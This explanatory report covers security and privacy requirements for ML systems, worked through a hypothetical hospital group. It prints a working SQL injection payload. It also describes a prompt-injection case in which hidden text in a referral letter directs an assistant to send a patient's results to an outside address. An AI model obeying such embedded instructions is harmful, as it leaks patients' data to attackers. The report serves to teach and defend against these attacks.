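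Google's VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights, protects a smaller unit. *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025) introduced it as the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy. Its guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Sinha and McKenna explain that if a fact appears in only one sequence, the model has essentially not learned it, but if many sequences contain it, the model can generally supply it. They add that protecting each person would be better where developers can tell whose data is whose, which is possible for a hospital but usually not for text from the web.

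The *VaultGemma* technical report (2025) counts repeated sequences separately. Google's sampling could include one document up to seven times, so the guarantee for its text may be as weak as ε = 14. Google prompted VaultGemma with the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and detected no memorised continuations, whereas every earlier Gemma model had reproduced some.

*Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (Diwan, Wang and Alabi) repeated the test with 14,460 passages that appear at least five times in the Pile, a public text collection. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, a model trained with a similar recipe but without differential privacy. The guarantee never covered repeated text, so this result does not break it, and the reduction of about 30% is useful. But a hospital would be wrong to assume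 from "ε = 2, no detectable memorisation" that a paragraph copied between 50 referral letters was safe.

A developer who starts from somebody else's model should also ask which stage of training the guarantee covers. The VaultGemma team warn that applying differential privacy only to fine-tuning leaves the original training data exposed, because fine-tuning does not erase what the model has memorised.

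### Evaluating a supplier's claim

If a supplier offered the hospital group a model "with ε = 1", the group could draw many questions from the NIST guidelines. The final version (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025) arranges these questions as a pyramid. In the draft, ε and the unit of privacy are at the top, the algorithm's correctness, usefulness and bias are below them, and security, access control, the choice of whom to trust and data collection are at the bottom. Each layer depends on those beneath it.

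The draft regards ε ≤ 1 as strong in most cases, but many real deployments use values between 1 and 20, whose effect depends on the situation. Two values of ε are comparable only if δ and the unit are the same. The same guarantee can be reported as ε = 1.45 with δ = 10⁻² or as ε = 4.39 with δ = 10⁻²⁰, so a supplier could make a guarantee look stronger by choosing a large δ. Gomez and colleagues show that a method with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ can be more private than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵, though most buyers would assume the opposite.

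The specialists interviewed for *We Need a Standard* (2025) wanted a privacy label with nine kinds of information, including the unit of privacy, the algorithm and its settings, the results of attacks, and how useful the output remains. No such label is standard yet, so a buyer has to ask for each item. The buyer should also ask what else the supplier has released from the same records, because the privacy guarantee for one model doesn't cover an ordinary model trained on the same patients' data.

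### What it costs in accuracy and computing

Gomez and colleagues reproduce figures for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs, in which models trained privately from scratch reach 56.8% accuracy at ε = 1 and 81.4% at ε = 8. Models trained without privacy protection exceed 99%. Private training that started from a model pretrained on ImageNet's public photographs reached 94.7% at ε = 1 and 96.7% at ε = 8. Public data can therefore recover most of the lost accuracy, at least when it resembles the private data. ImageNet would probably help less with chest scans.

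DP-SGD adds noise to every weight, so larger models receive more noise in total. With σ = 4 and batches of 800 patients (1% of 80,000), the noise in the average gradient has a typical length of 4*C* · √*d* / 800 for a model with *d* weights. This is about 0.02*C* for the risk score's 21 weights. For a scan model with a million weights it is 5*C*, five times the longest possible average gradient. Training can still make progress because the noise points in a new direction at each step and partly cancels, but it is slower and less accurate.

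A larger batch reduces the effect of the noise. Sinha and McKenna mainly advise training a much smaller model with a much larger batch than usual. Google trained VaultGemma for 100,000 steps on 2,048 specialised chips, with batches averaging about 518,000 sequences. The training processed some 53 trillion tokens, or about four passes over a collection of 13 trillion, for a model small enough to run on a phone. The hospital group has too few patients to copy this, whatever its budget.

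The next table compares VaultGemma with an ordinary Google model of the same size and with GPT-2, from 2019. All figures are percentages. The first three rows are test scores from Google's report. The last two come from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026), which had each model write encyclopedia articles, used a program to split the text into single claims, and checked each claim against Wikipedia.

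| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Correct claims, science articles | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |
| Correct claims, AI articles | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |

Google describes the result as comparable to ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. The most discouraging scores in the table are for the science articles. Wikipedia's editors wrote them after GPT-2 came out, so GPT-2 had not trained on them and VaultGemma probably had, yet the two models scored about the same.

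Ramesh and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model on 20,355 Wikipedia articles. On articles about AI, 37.7% of its claims were correct without differential privacy, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The model scored 32.9% before fine-tuning. Where the privately trained models had failed to learn something, they made false statements rather than just leaving it out. Perplexity, the usual measure of how well a language model predicts text, was often better for the private models, so a team that checked only perplexity would have missed the problem.

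Ramesh and colleagues also trained a small model on invented facts. At ε of 13 or less it learned none of them, even those it saw 60 times in each of 15 passes. The facts filled only 580 training examples per pass, which left little data to offset the noise, and a larger collection would probably do better. The hospital's assistant would still be a poor candidate for private fine-tuning on referral letters. The group could instead leave the letters out of training and have the assistant look them up, with access control limiting who sees which letter.

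### Who bears the loss

Small groups of patients lose the most, and how the noise adds up explains much of this. With the earlier settings (1% batches, σ = 4 and 100 passes), training takes 10,000 steps. Each patient takes part in about 100 steps and can push the weights by at most *C* each time, or about 100*C* in total. The noise in any one direction adds up to 4*C* · √10,000 = 400*C*. One patient's push is at most about a quarter of the noise, so it is too small to detect reliably.

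If four patients with the same rare condition had perfectly aligned gradients, their combined contribution would only equal the noise, while that of forty would be ten times as large. Real gradients align less well, so a real group would have to be bigger before the model learned anything reliable about it. A larger privacy budget or more patients overall would lower this threshold, but noise that hides one patient always obscures what a handful of patients have in common.

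Clipping makes this worse because it shortens the longest gradients, which come from patients whom the model gets badly wrong. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, lists the amplification of existing bias and sensitivity to settings such as the clipping limit among DP-SGD's drawbacks. Gary Howarth, who co-wrote the final guidelines, says in NIST's announcement that small groups tend to stand out more and may need more noise, which would reduce the model's accuracy for them further. A single accuracy figure can hide these differences. If the scan model loses one point overall, that could mean one point for everyone or 50 points for the 2% of patients with an uncommon condition.

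### Techniques that hide data during training

Several other techniques are also called privacy-preserving training. *A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy* (2025) distinguishes forms of differential privacy by whom people trust with the raw data, and the same distinction is useful for these techniques.

When hospitals train a model by federated learning, each keeps its own scans, trains a copy of the model locally, and sends only the changes in the weights to a central server. The server and the other hospitals never receive the scans, but the changes can still reveal something about them, so many systems add secure aggregation. In its simplest form, one hospital adds a secret random number to its update and another subtracts the same number, so the server receives two meaningless values whose sum is correct. Real systems do this for every pair of participants and every weight.

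Trusted hardware processors keep memory encrypted, which hides data from the computer's owner as long as the chip has no flaw. Encrypted computation goes further by letting a computer work on data it cannot decrypt, but it is too slow to be practical for training a large scan model.

None of these techniques changes what the finished model has learned. If five hospitals train a model together and the server never sees a scan, the model can come out much the same as if they had pooled their data, and a customer can run the same membership attack on it. Differential privacy limits what the finished model reveals about individual records, but in its standard form a trusted party has to hold the raw data. The techniques therefore work best together. For example, each hospital can add a share of the noise before secure aggregation, so that nobody ever sees a total without enough noise.

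Synthetic data consists of artificial records from a generator trained on real ones. It is not necessarily anonymous, because a generator that memorised a patient can reproduce that patient's record. If the group trains the generator with differential privacy, its output has the same guarantee and the same trouble with rare conditions. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain records had never been in its training data. Retraining without those records guarantees this. Splitting the patients among several smaller models reduces the computation, because only one model needs retraining. Faster methods adjust the existing weights, but their results are hard to verify. Training with a small ε limits any one patient's influence on the model, but it does not delete the patient's records from the database or help when a hundred patients must be removed at once.

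### A training requirement for the hospital models

With invented numbers, the group could write:

*Over all the group's models together, no patient shall face a privacy loss above ε = 2 at δ = 10⁻⁶. One patient's data means every scan and every field that the group holds on that person. The scan model may use up to 1.5 of this and the risk score up to 0.5, including every retraining and every trial run that the group uses to choose settings. Once a patient's total reaches the limit, the group shall leave that patient out of later training.*

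*The group shall combine each patient's scans into one gradient before clipping, and shall use a published library for batch selection, clipping, noise and accounting. With each model it shall publish ε, δ, μ, the unit of protection and the noise level.*

*Before release, a tester shall run the 64-model membership attack on this training method and then delete the 64 models. If the result shows with 95% confidence that ε is above 1.5, the group shall withhold the scan model until it has found the fault.*

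*On patients outside the training data, the scan model shall flag at least 95 of every 100 urgent scans overall, and at least 90 of every 100 in each age band, each sex and each common condition.*

At ε = 1.5, no attack on the scan model can identify more than about 0.45% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The model would therefore provably meet the leakage requirement's 0.5% limit for every patient and against every attack, including ones unknown to the tester. The audit is meant to catch errors in the code. Trial runs count toward the privacy budget because the patients' data influence which settings are chosen, so the group can save budget by choosing settings on public scans.

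The risk score should meet its share easily, since training adds little noise to its 21 numbers. The scan model may well fail. It would have to start from a model trained on public images, and even then it might miss the accuracy targets with 80,000 patients, particularly if the group also uses adversarial training, which lowers accuracy too. The fourth paragraph can cover only conditions common enough to test, so a radiologist should keep reading the scans of patients with rare conditions, whatever the model flags.

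If the targets conflict, the engineers will be tempted to raise ε, because doing so improves every accuracy figure, and no test result gets worse until an attack succeeds. They should need the agreement of someone who represents the patients before raising it.

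## How do these requirements differ from classical software security requirements?

If the hospital group cannot meet its privacy target, it can raise ε a little and accept a weaker guarantee. Most classical security requirements cannot be relaxed by degrees. For example, one clinic either can read another clinic's results or it cannot. Much of the difference between classical requirements and those for an ML component follows from whether they can be partly met. The distinction is not sharp, though, since several of the hospital group's requirements are classical ones.

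### How engineers write and meet a classical requirement

A use case describes how a legitimate person gets something done with a system. For example, a clinic opens the result of a scan that it submitted. For security, engineers also write misuse cases, which describe what a hostile person would do. Here, a clinic changes the scan number in the web address and opens another clinic's result. Threat modelling turns up such cases systematically. The engineers trace the path that data takes through the system and ask, wherever it passes from one party's control to another's, what somebody could read, change or block. A credible misuse case leads to a requirement:

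*The service shall return a scan result only to the account that submitted the scan.*

Suppose a tester logs in as one clinic, requests another clinic's result and gets it. This is clearly a flaw, because the requirement is a rule and the code has broken it. A programmer traces the request through the code, finds a function that fetches results without comparing account numbers, and fixes it by adding two lines. The team then adds the tester's request to the tests that run before every release, so the same mistake cannot return unnoticed.

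If the group had bought this software, other hospitals would have the same flaw and would need to hear about it. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) describes the public system for sharing this information. A flaw in a product gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which everyone uses to refer to it. Separate schemes score its severity from 0 to 10 (CVSS) and list general types of mistake (CWE). The first CVE numbers date from 1999, and by August 2020 there were about 140,000. The numbers also matter legally. US rules tell civilian agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, and people usually take "known" to mean listed in the national database, which accepts only flaws with a CVE number.

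Classical software security requirements work because a rule can identify a flaw, the flaw has a specific location, someone can remove it, and every copy of the same version has it. Each of these conditions can fail for an ML component.

### Point by point

| Question | Classical requirement | Requirement on an ML component |
|---|---|---|
| What is protected? | Data and functions, from people without permission | Also the weights and the training records, from people with permission to send requests |
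| Can anyone specify "correct"? | Often, as a rule that no request may break | Rarely, so the requirement sets a share of right answers |
| Where does the flaw sit? | Usually in particular lines of code or settings | Across the weights, or in the training method |
| Can a test be exhaustive? | Sometimes, and a reviewer can often reason from the code | Only for very simple models or very small changes |
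| How do engineers fix it, and what breaks? | They patch a few lines, which may disturb nearby functions | They retrain, which may cost accuracy and makes earlier test results out of date |
| Who records the flaw? | The maker or a coordinator, in a public entry with a severity score | Usually nobody |
| Can anyone undo the harm? | Partly, by changing passwords, restoring backups and deleting data | Not by deleting the data, because the weights keep its influence |

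An access rule permits or forbids each request, but most attacks on the hospital's models consist of permitted requests. The clinic with the altered scan, the rival who buys 20,000 answers and the insurer who checks a patient's record all log in and pay. The group therefore has to limit what users can achieve by combining permitted requests. Statistical offices faced this problem long before ML, because someone could combine published totals to work out one household's income. Researchers first developed differential privacy to address this problem.

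Spring and colleagues count as a vulnerability anything that lets someone violate a written or implied security policy. It is hard to say which policy a single misread scan violates, because ISO's quality standard for AI accepts that a model will sometimes be wrong. The group's evasion requirement therefore counts correct answers over 2,000 scans. It also limits the attacker to changes of 4/255 per pixel, whereas the rule about scan results applies to any request.

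Spring and colleagues doubt that such limits describe real attackers. Computer permissions are often all or nothing, so someone who can change a file can usually change all of it and has no reason to make only a small change. They suggest that a limit may make sense when evidence supports it or another safeguard, such as a human guard, enforces it. In the hospital's case, the radiologist is that guard. If the group stopped having radiologists read the flagged scans, the requirement would lose its justification even though the model had not changed.

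Some classical security requirements can be tested exhaustively. If the group has 200 customers, there are 39,800 ways for one to ask for another's result, and a script that sends ten requests a second can try them all in 66 minutes. A scan model can't be tested this way, because even a small scan of 10,000 pixels, each of which may change by up to four brightness levels in either direction, has about 9^10,000 permitted versions, a number with more than 9,500 digits. Most classical software also has too many possible inputs to test exhaustively, since even a search box accepts endless strings. But a reviewer can read the code, see that every request passes through the same comparison, and draw a conclusion about all of them, which nobody can do by reading a scan model's weights.

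The risk score is an exception because an engineer can check it exactly, even though its weights come from training. So the difficulty comes more from a model's size and complexity than from its having learned from data. Classical guarantees can also stop holding. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models.

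### Where the flaw sits and what a fix does

Spring and colleagues distinguish flaws in a product's configuration, its code, the protocol it follows and its underlying algorithm. The CVE numbering system works well for flaws in code. For example, a memory error in TensorFlow, a widely used ML library, received a CVE number like any other. Evasion is a flaw in the algorithm, because classifiers trained by gradient descent are generally vulnerable to it.

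The precedents come from cryptography, where the weaknesses researchers found in the DES cipher in the early 1990s affected every protocol that used it. According to Spring and colleagues, the last comparable case was probably the practical attack in 2008 on MD5, a method for fingerprinting files. Engineers could replace MD5 with a stronger method, but they have no replacement for gradient training that produces an accurate scan model without the weakness. Chen and Babar describe such weaknesses as inherent limitations that developers cannot yet fully fix. Models can also inherit one another's weaknesses. Chen and Babar cite a finding that over 87% of the Android apps built on one version of TensorFlow were structurally similar, and that an attack succeeded against all ten representative apps.

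Security engineers distinguish a fix, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, from a mitigation, which only reduces the harm. By that standard, adversarial training is a mitigation, and the only complete fix for evasion is to stop using the model.

Retraining also requires more testing than patching. The group can check the two-line patch by rerunning its automatic tests, which might take minutes. Retraining may change any of the weights, so the group has to repeat its evasion and leakage tests, which take at least ten working days. A defence added against evasion might have made leakage worse, and nobody could tell by inspecting it. Patches can break things too, as when a hospital device stops working after a software update, but the programmer can usually say which functions a patch might affect.

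### Recording a flaw that nobody can patch

Spring and colleagues asked what would happen if ML flaws received CVE numbers. The CVE rules already allow this, because they don't define a vulnerability strictly and they count whatever a product's owner considers a vulnerability in its product. But the numbers would be hard to act on. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, where Spring worked, has published a note explaining that attackers can make classifiers trained by gradient descent give arbitrary wrong answers, but the note has no CVE number. For a flawed protocol, a number shows that the protocol's designer has to act, but gradient descent has no owner who could do so. If the note did get a number, an agency ordered to patch every known vulnerability could comply only by switching off its classifiers.

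Severity is also hard to rate. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) argues that CVSS handles learning behaviour and dependence on data poorly. It proposes vulnerability entries that also record the type of model and the root cause, such as a data problem. Its sample entry gives severity as a range, "High to Critical", instead of a numeric score. A single number may be the wrong aim, because severity depends on how the model is used. If a model that flags medical scans is vulnerable to altered images, the weakness matters little where a radiologist reads every scan, but a great deal where the flag alone decides which patients wait.

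Few AI security problems reach the public register of vulnerabilities. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2025) used a trained classifier to find 312,868 security discussions on Hugging Face and GitHub, two sites where developers share models and code. Only 320 of them, about one in a thousand, referred to a CVE number, the identifier for a publicly recorded vulnerability. This ratio overstates the gap, since many discussions must concern the same flaw or no new flaw, and 13.3% of a hand-checked sample were not about security. Even so, a hospital that found no entry for a model in the national vulnerability database would have learned very little about whether the model was secure.

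An entry without a patch would still be useful to a buyer because it could state the attack, the conditions under which it works and the safeguards that the system around the model needs. A small clinic, for example, would not otherwise learn that every flagged scan needs a human reader.

### SQL injection, worked through

The comparison that engineers reach for most often is between prompt injection and SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly 30 years old. Suppose the group's website lets clinics look up referral letters by surname. A careless programmer builds the command to the database, in the language SQL, by pasting whatever the user types between two quotation marks. For clinic number 7 and a patient called Smith, the command is:

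`SELECT letter FROM letters WHERE clinic = 7 AND surname = 'Smith'`

Somebody at clinic 7 then types `x' OR '1'='1` in place of a surname, and the command becomes:

`SELECT letter FROM letters WHERE clinic = 7 AND surname = 'x' OR '1'='1'`

The typed quotation mark ends the surname early, and the database treats the rest as part of the command. Since 1 always equals 1, the condition is true for every letter, and clinic 7 receives the letters of every clinic.

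The cure is a parameterised query, in which the programmer sends the command with gaps:

`SELECT letter FROM letters WHERE clinic = ? AND surname = ?`

The database works out the structure of the command while the gaps are still empty. Only then does it fill them in, and it looks for a patient whose surname is literally `x' OR '1'='1`. There is none. The input cannot alter the command, because the command was complete before the input arrived. The requirement is one line long, and a reviewer can check it by reading the code:

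*Every database query shall pass user input as a parameter.*

### Why the same cure fails for prompt injection

For example, the group's language-model assistant receives its operator's instructions, followed by the referral letter. Somebody has added a line to the letter, in white type on a white page, with an instruction to send the patient's latest results to an outside address.

The programmer could put markers around the letter and strip out any that the attacker has typed, the equivalent of escaping quotation marks in SQL. This guarantees that the letter arrives between the markers, but the model may still follow instructions in it, because the model's response depends on its weights and no parser forces it to treat the letter as data.

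In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the centre, calls the comparison dangerous because language models don't distinguish instructions from data. A database engine carries out instructions and stores or compares data, so engineers can enforce the difference, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from the text so far. David C concludes that nobody may ever mitigate prompt injection as completely as SQL injection. Attempts to mark data, detect attacks or train models to prioritize instructions all impose a distinction that the technology itself lacks.

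Willison, the developer who named prompt injection in 2022, called that year for a parameterised prompt, an interface with separate fields for instructions and input, but suspected that it would be very hard to build. Companies now offer separate fields, but the model still receives their contents as a single sequence.

Others find the comparison more useful. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, place prompt injection in a family of attacks that goes back to the buffer overflows of the 1990s, in which an attacker's data overwrites the memory that controls a program. In all of these attacks, data and commands share a channel. Engineers brought the older ones under control by changing how systems were structured, not by getting better at detecting hostile input. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent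 AI Systems* (2026) finds "real merit" in the comparison and expects a similar change of architecture, perhaps special tokens that mark where trusted text ends.

Researchers disagree about whether a future model could enforce such a boundary internally. The evidence so far gives reason for doubt. Even Narisetty and colleagues point out that natural language lacks the grammar that lets a database separate code from data, and they cite measurements in which neither prompting nor further training reliably produced a separation. Training models to ignore injected instructions has not stopped adaptive attacks either. Newer models do much better, but a low attack success rate is a weaker guarantee than a command that no input can change.

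The two attacks can also combine. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) describes chatbots that turn a user's request into SQL and run it. The attacker asks for something harmful in plain language, and the model writes the command. Parameterised queries don't prevent this, because the attacker's words shape the command itself, not just a value inside it. In the case the paper discusses, the chatbot could reach every table in the database and run any kind of command.

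### Moving the requirement out of the model

Both sides largely agree on what to do now. Narisetty and colleagues conclude that engineers must enforce the separation outside the model. David C treats the model as a "confused deputy", a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model can still be tricked, so the system around it has to limit the damage with ordinary code. A model reading someone's text should have only that person's privileges, a simple rule that David C takes from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) proposes controlling which data may flow into the prompt.

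For the hospital's assistant, the rule could become:

*While the assistant handles a letter from outside the group, it shall be able to read only that letter and the list of free appointments, and to propose a booking for a clerk to confirm. A tester shall replace the model with a program that sends whatever commands the tester types. The tester shall not manage to read or change anything else.*

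Replacing the model assumes that the worst possible injection has already succeeded. Unlike attack success rates measured on the model itself, the result therefore stays valid if someone invents a better injection or the group switches models. This is a classical access test that the group's ordinary security staff could run.

This makes the assistant less useful, since it can no longer look at the patient's history before choosing an appointment. A hostile letter can still make it propose the wrong appointment, and then the clerk has to catch the mistake. David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

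*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* adds that parameterised queries never solved the problems of logins, sessions or access control for websites. Similarly, even with a perfect defence against prompt injection, a patient's details could still reach the wrong person if the assistant hands a task to a billing agent with wider access, because this kind of leak doesn't require hostile text.

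### The case that AI security is ordinary security

This focus on models may lead the hospital group to set the wrong priorities. An ML component runs inside ordinary software, and an attacker who can log in as an administrator doesn't need a gradient-based attack on the model.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) gave the best-known version of this argument in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that came from adversarial examples. A security company then gave them data from its phishing detector, which uses deep learning to recognise fake websites. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data, and the few others that the researchers examined closely used tricks known for decades.

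The effort an attack takes explains much of this. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a 2021 contest in which teams tried to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-place team needed 608 and was the first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers who count queries miss the working time, which also matters to a real attacker. The argument persists in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which repeats that there is no concrete evidence of attackers using gradients to evade network intrusion detectors, which outsiders can rarely inspect or query.

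The dishonest clinic will probably think the same way. Its easiest way to get an urgent flag is to send a scan from another patient whose case really is urgent, which takes no knowledge of ML. The group can catch that with ordinary code that compares each new scan with earlier ones.

What developers report points in the same direction. Nguyen and colleagues read 753 of the discussions they had collected and sorted the problems in them:

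| Where the problem lay | Times reported |
|---|---|
| System and software | 945 |
| External tools and services | 339 |
| Model | 164 |
| Data | 77 |

Ordinary software and tools account for 84% of the total. This share is a little inflated because the largest category, with 325 reports, consists of incompatibilities that cause crashes, which many engineers would call plain bugs. Without them, the share is still 80%. In 85 cases, the problem was a model file format that can run hidden code.

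ISO also calls established cybersecurity practices essential in its summary of ISO/IEC 27090. One respondent in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, said more bluntly, "The model is not where the vulnerability is - it is in the AI system."

### The Binance theft

The largest recent example is the theft of about $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026. The FBI blames a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it. Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026) follows the company's incident report step by step:

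- In June, an engineer looking for an AI coding tool installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program that installs other software on Macs. Binance replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who worked on its wallets.
- In September, a second engineer went through interviews for an invented job and ran the "assessment" on a company computer. It contained malware that Binance's security tools did not detect.
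- On 20 October, the attackers used that computer and an internal Binance AI tool to take control of two more engineers' machines. One of them held a token that allowed its holder to deploy software.
- On 29 October, they deployed a malicious script, reached the service that signs transactions, and gave a program of their own partial control over one of the exchange's wallets.

Ori Segal, head of the security company Cybore, identified the AI tool as the new element of the hack, according to UA.News' *Expert says Binance's internal AI was used in hack*. The other elements (the infected installer, fake recruiter, malicious file, reused credentials and overly broad permission to deploy) did not require a language model.

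HeadTopics' *Binance reports $9 billion North Korea hack involving fake job interviews* notes that Binance has not explained what the tool was or how the attackers used it. They may have injected instructions into it or just used its existing access from a machine they already controlled. The difference matters for research on prompt injection but less for security requirements, because limiting the tool's privileges would have helped in both cases. The theft is good evidence for starting with conventional controls. It also suggests that an AI tool with access to many machines should be protected like any other privileged account.

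### How far the argument goes

Conventional controls should come first, though that doesn't mean they are enough. A group should disable former employees' passwords before it hires someone to run AutoAttack.

Apruzzese and colleagues admitted that they could not yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients. Incident databases are a poor place to find out, because they contain only what somebody noticed and reported, and a clinic that doesn't notice altered scans won't report them. Developers' posts have the same bias, because they complain about crashes but can easily miss that a model reveals who was in its training data when it keeps working normally. About 6% of the posts that Nguyen and colleagues read reported exposed data, but fewer than 1% offered a remedy for any data problem.

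The evidence from 2022 is also dated. AI companies have since reported large distillation campaigns, and researchers have collected prompt injections from real websites. Neither kind of attack needs gradients. Attackers do seem to choose methods that take little effort, as Apruzzese and colleagues argued, but some of those methods now work only against models.

### Which requirements carry over

Many of the hospital group's requirements are classical and need no change. Nobody may copy the weight file, one clinic may not read another's results, and the service must keep answering when a customer floods it with requests. The fingerprint check on downloaded model files and the limits on the assistant's privileges are also classical requirements. A tester can check all of them without knowing how the model works.

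Others keep a classical aim but need a new measure, because the rule that nothing forbidden may happen gives way to a number:

| Aim | Classical check | Measure for an ML component |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders cannot corrupt results | No forbidden change succeeds | Share of altered scans that the model still gets right, within a stated limit |
| Outsiders cannot learn who is a patient | No forbidden request returns a record | Share of training patients found at 0.1% false accusations |
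| Rivals cannot take the product | Nobody copies the file | How good a copy a stated sum of money buys |
| Outsiders cannot give commands | Every query uses parameters | Share of tasks in which an injection succeeds within a stated number of attempts |
| Nobody hides a function in the product | A reviewer reads every change to the code | Whether the checks identify a contributor who plants bad labels |

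Unlike a classical access rule, each of these measures needs a stated testing effort and an expiry date. A sensible team still retests an access rule after changing the code.

Two of the group's obligations have no real counterpart in classical software security. One is the privacy budget, which every future version of every model has to share. The other is removing a person's influence from a finished product. For ordinary software, deleting a patient's row is enough, apart from backups and copies that have already left. For the models, the requirement might read:

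*When a patient withdraws, the group shall delete the patient's records within 30 days and, within 90 days, replace every model trained on them with one trained without them. For each model in service, the group shall keep a list of the patients whose records trained it, and a tester shall check the list against the withdrawals.*

The tester checks a list because querying the model could not show that the patient's influence is gone. The group would retrain about four times a year, and each retraining uses some of the privacy budget of the patients who remain. If the scan model's total of ε = 1.5 had to last two years, each of the eight versions could use less than 0.19 under simple addition. Tighter accounting would allow somewhat more, but probably not enough for a model that finds urgent scans reliably. The group would have to either retrain less often, which would keep withdrawn patients'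 influence in the model for longer, or accept a weaker privacy guarantee for everyone else.

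## What do development teams do about these risks, and what makes them act?

Few development teams write requirements like the hospital group's. Most of the evidence on what teams do comes from five studies published between 2020 and 2023. These studies cover evasion, poisoning, leakage and theft, but contain almost nothing on prompt injection because agents built on language models were not yet common. The newer studies are small, but they give a better idea of what makes a team act, and the law comes up often.

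### How few teams defended their models

For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations for Microsoft, speaking at each to the developer in charge of the models and the person in charge of security. All 28 said AI security mattered to their business, but only three said they secured their ML systems. Another 22 said they did not, and three government bodies gave no usable answer. The paper's introduction says 25 of the 28 lacked the right tools, which seems to include the three government bodies. Only six organisations were ready to assign staff to the problem. One analyst, who worried mainly about targeted phishing emails and malware, said attacks on models looked "futuristic".

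These organisations were probably ahead of other companies in defending their models, because most worked in fields such as cybersecurity, healthcare and banking, and the researchers had picked organisations with fairly mature ML. The share of all companies that defended their models in 2020 was therefore probably lower than three in 25.

Individuals gave similar answers. In *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (2023), Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers recruited through a freelancing site. The job advertisement did not mention security, so it should not have attracted people particularly interested in it. Nearly half had never heard of attacks on models, and 20 of the 21 had never implemented a defence. Only one had tested a model for vulnerability to attacks before release, and none monitored a running model for them.

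Practitioners who consider machine-learning security important do not necessarily know more about it. Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021) surveyed 83 practitioners online in 2020 for *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*. They described four attacks, including poisoning and evasion, and 24% of respondents had heard of none of them. Yet 65% called securing models important or very important. Respondents' awareness scores, based on how many attacks and defences they knew, had almost no correlation with their importance ratings (0.07, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one).

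Awareness rose with years of experience in ML (a correlation of 0.36) but not with academic degrees. People who worked with data about identifiable individuals scored about the same as people whose data did not concern individuals. Participants were unpaid, and only 94 of the 1,471 people who opened the questionnaire finished it. Those who finished were probably more interested in security than the rest, so 24% is likely an underestimate.

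### What builders picture when they hear "attack"

In *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2021), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues asked 15 people at European start-ups to draw how their ML systems worked and mark where somebody could attack them. When the subject was attacks on models, many talked about ordinary break-ins instead. A healthcare worker asked about evasion talked about the access keys an attacker would need. Another took "backdoor" to mean a tampered software library. A third thought that membership inference required logging in to the company's computers.

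This confusion leads practitioners to overlook some attacks. One engineer whom Mink and colleagues interviewed worked for a company that offers its models through an interface. The engineer thought altered inputs were a danger only if somebody got deep into the company's servers, but any customer can send one. A data scientist in banking expected the security team to stop attackers before they reached the models, but the bank's clients could already query the models. The hospital group's clinics have the same kind of access as those clients.

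People also have defences that they do not recognise. Eight of the 15 start-up employees mentioned a measure that makes a model harder to attack, often without having security in mind. Three had a person check the model's work, and others retrained the model regularly to improve accuracy. A team can easily drop such a measure to save money without realising that it has removed a defence.

Six of the 15 start-ups described several uses of ML within a project, and five drew the larger product around their models, whereas academic researchers mostly study one model at a time. A team needs this broader view to limit the damage when a model fails.

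Practitioners also worried about different attacks than researchers did. When Kumar and colleagues asked which single attack would hurt most, ten organisations named poisoning, six named model theft and only two named adversarial examples, although most academic work had been on such evasion attacks. Seven of the start-up employees doubted that an attacker would have the motive or the ability to attack their models. One, who worked in medicine, could not see what anybody would gain from fooling the model. A clinic that earns more for urgent cases could gain from it, but recognising that motive requires knowing how clinics are paid.

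### Attacks that teams had noticed

The best figures on incidents come from Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, who surveyed 139 practitioners. They asked whether anybody had ever got around the respondent's AI systems, and 24 people (17.3%) said yes. The researchers then sorted the descriptions:

| What the respondent described | Replies |
|---|---|
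| Evasion or poisoning of a model | 5 |
| Data breach | 6 |
| Other conventional attack, such as stolen computing power | 4 |
| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |

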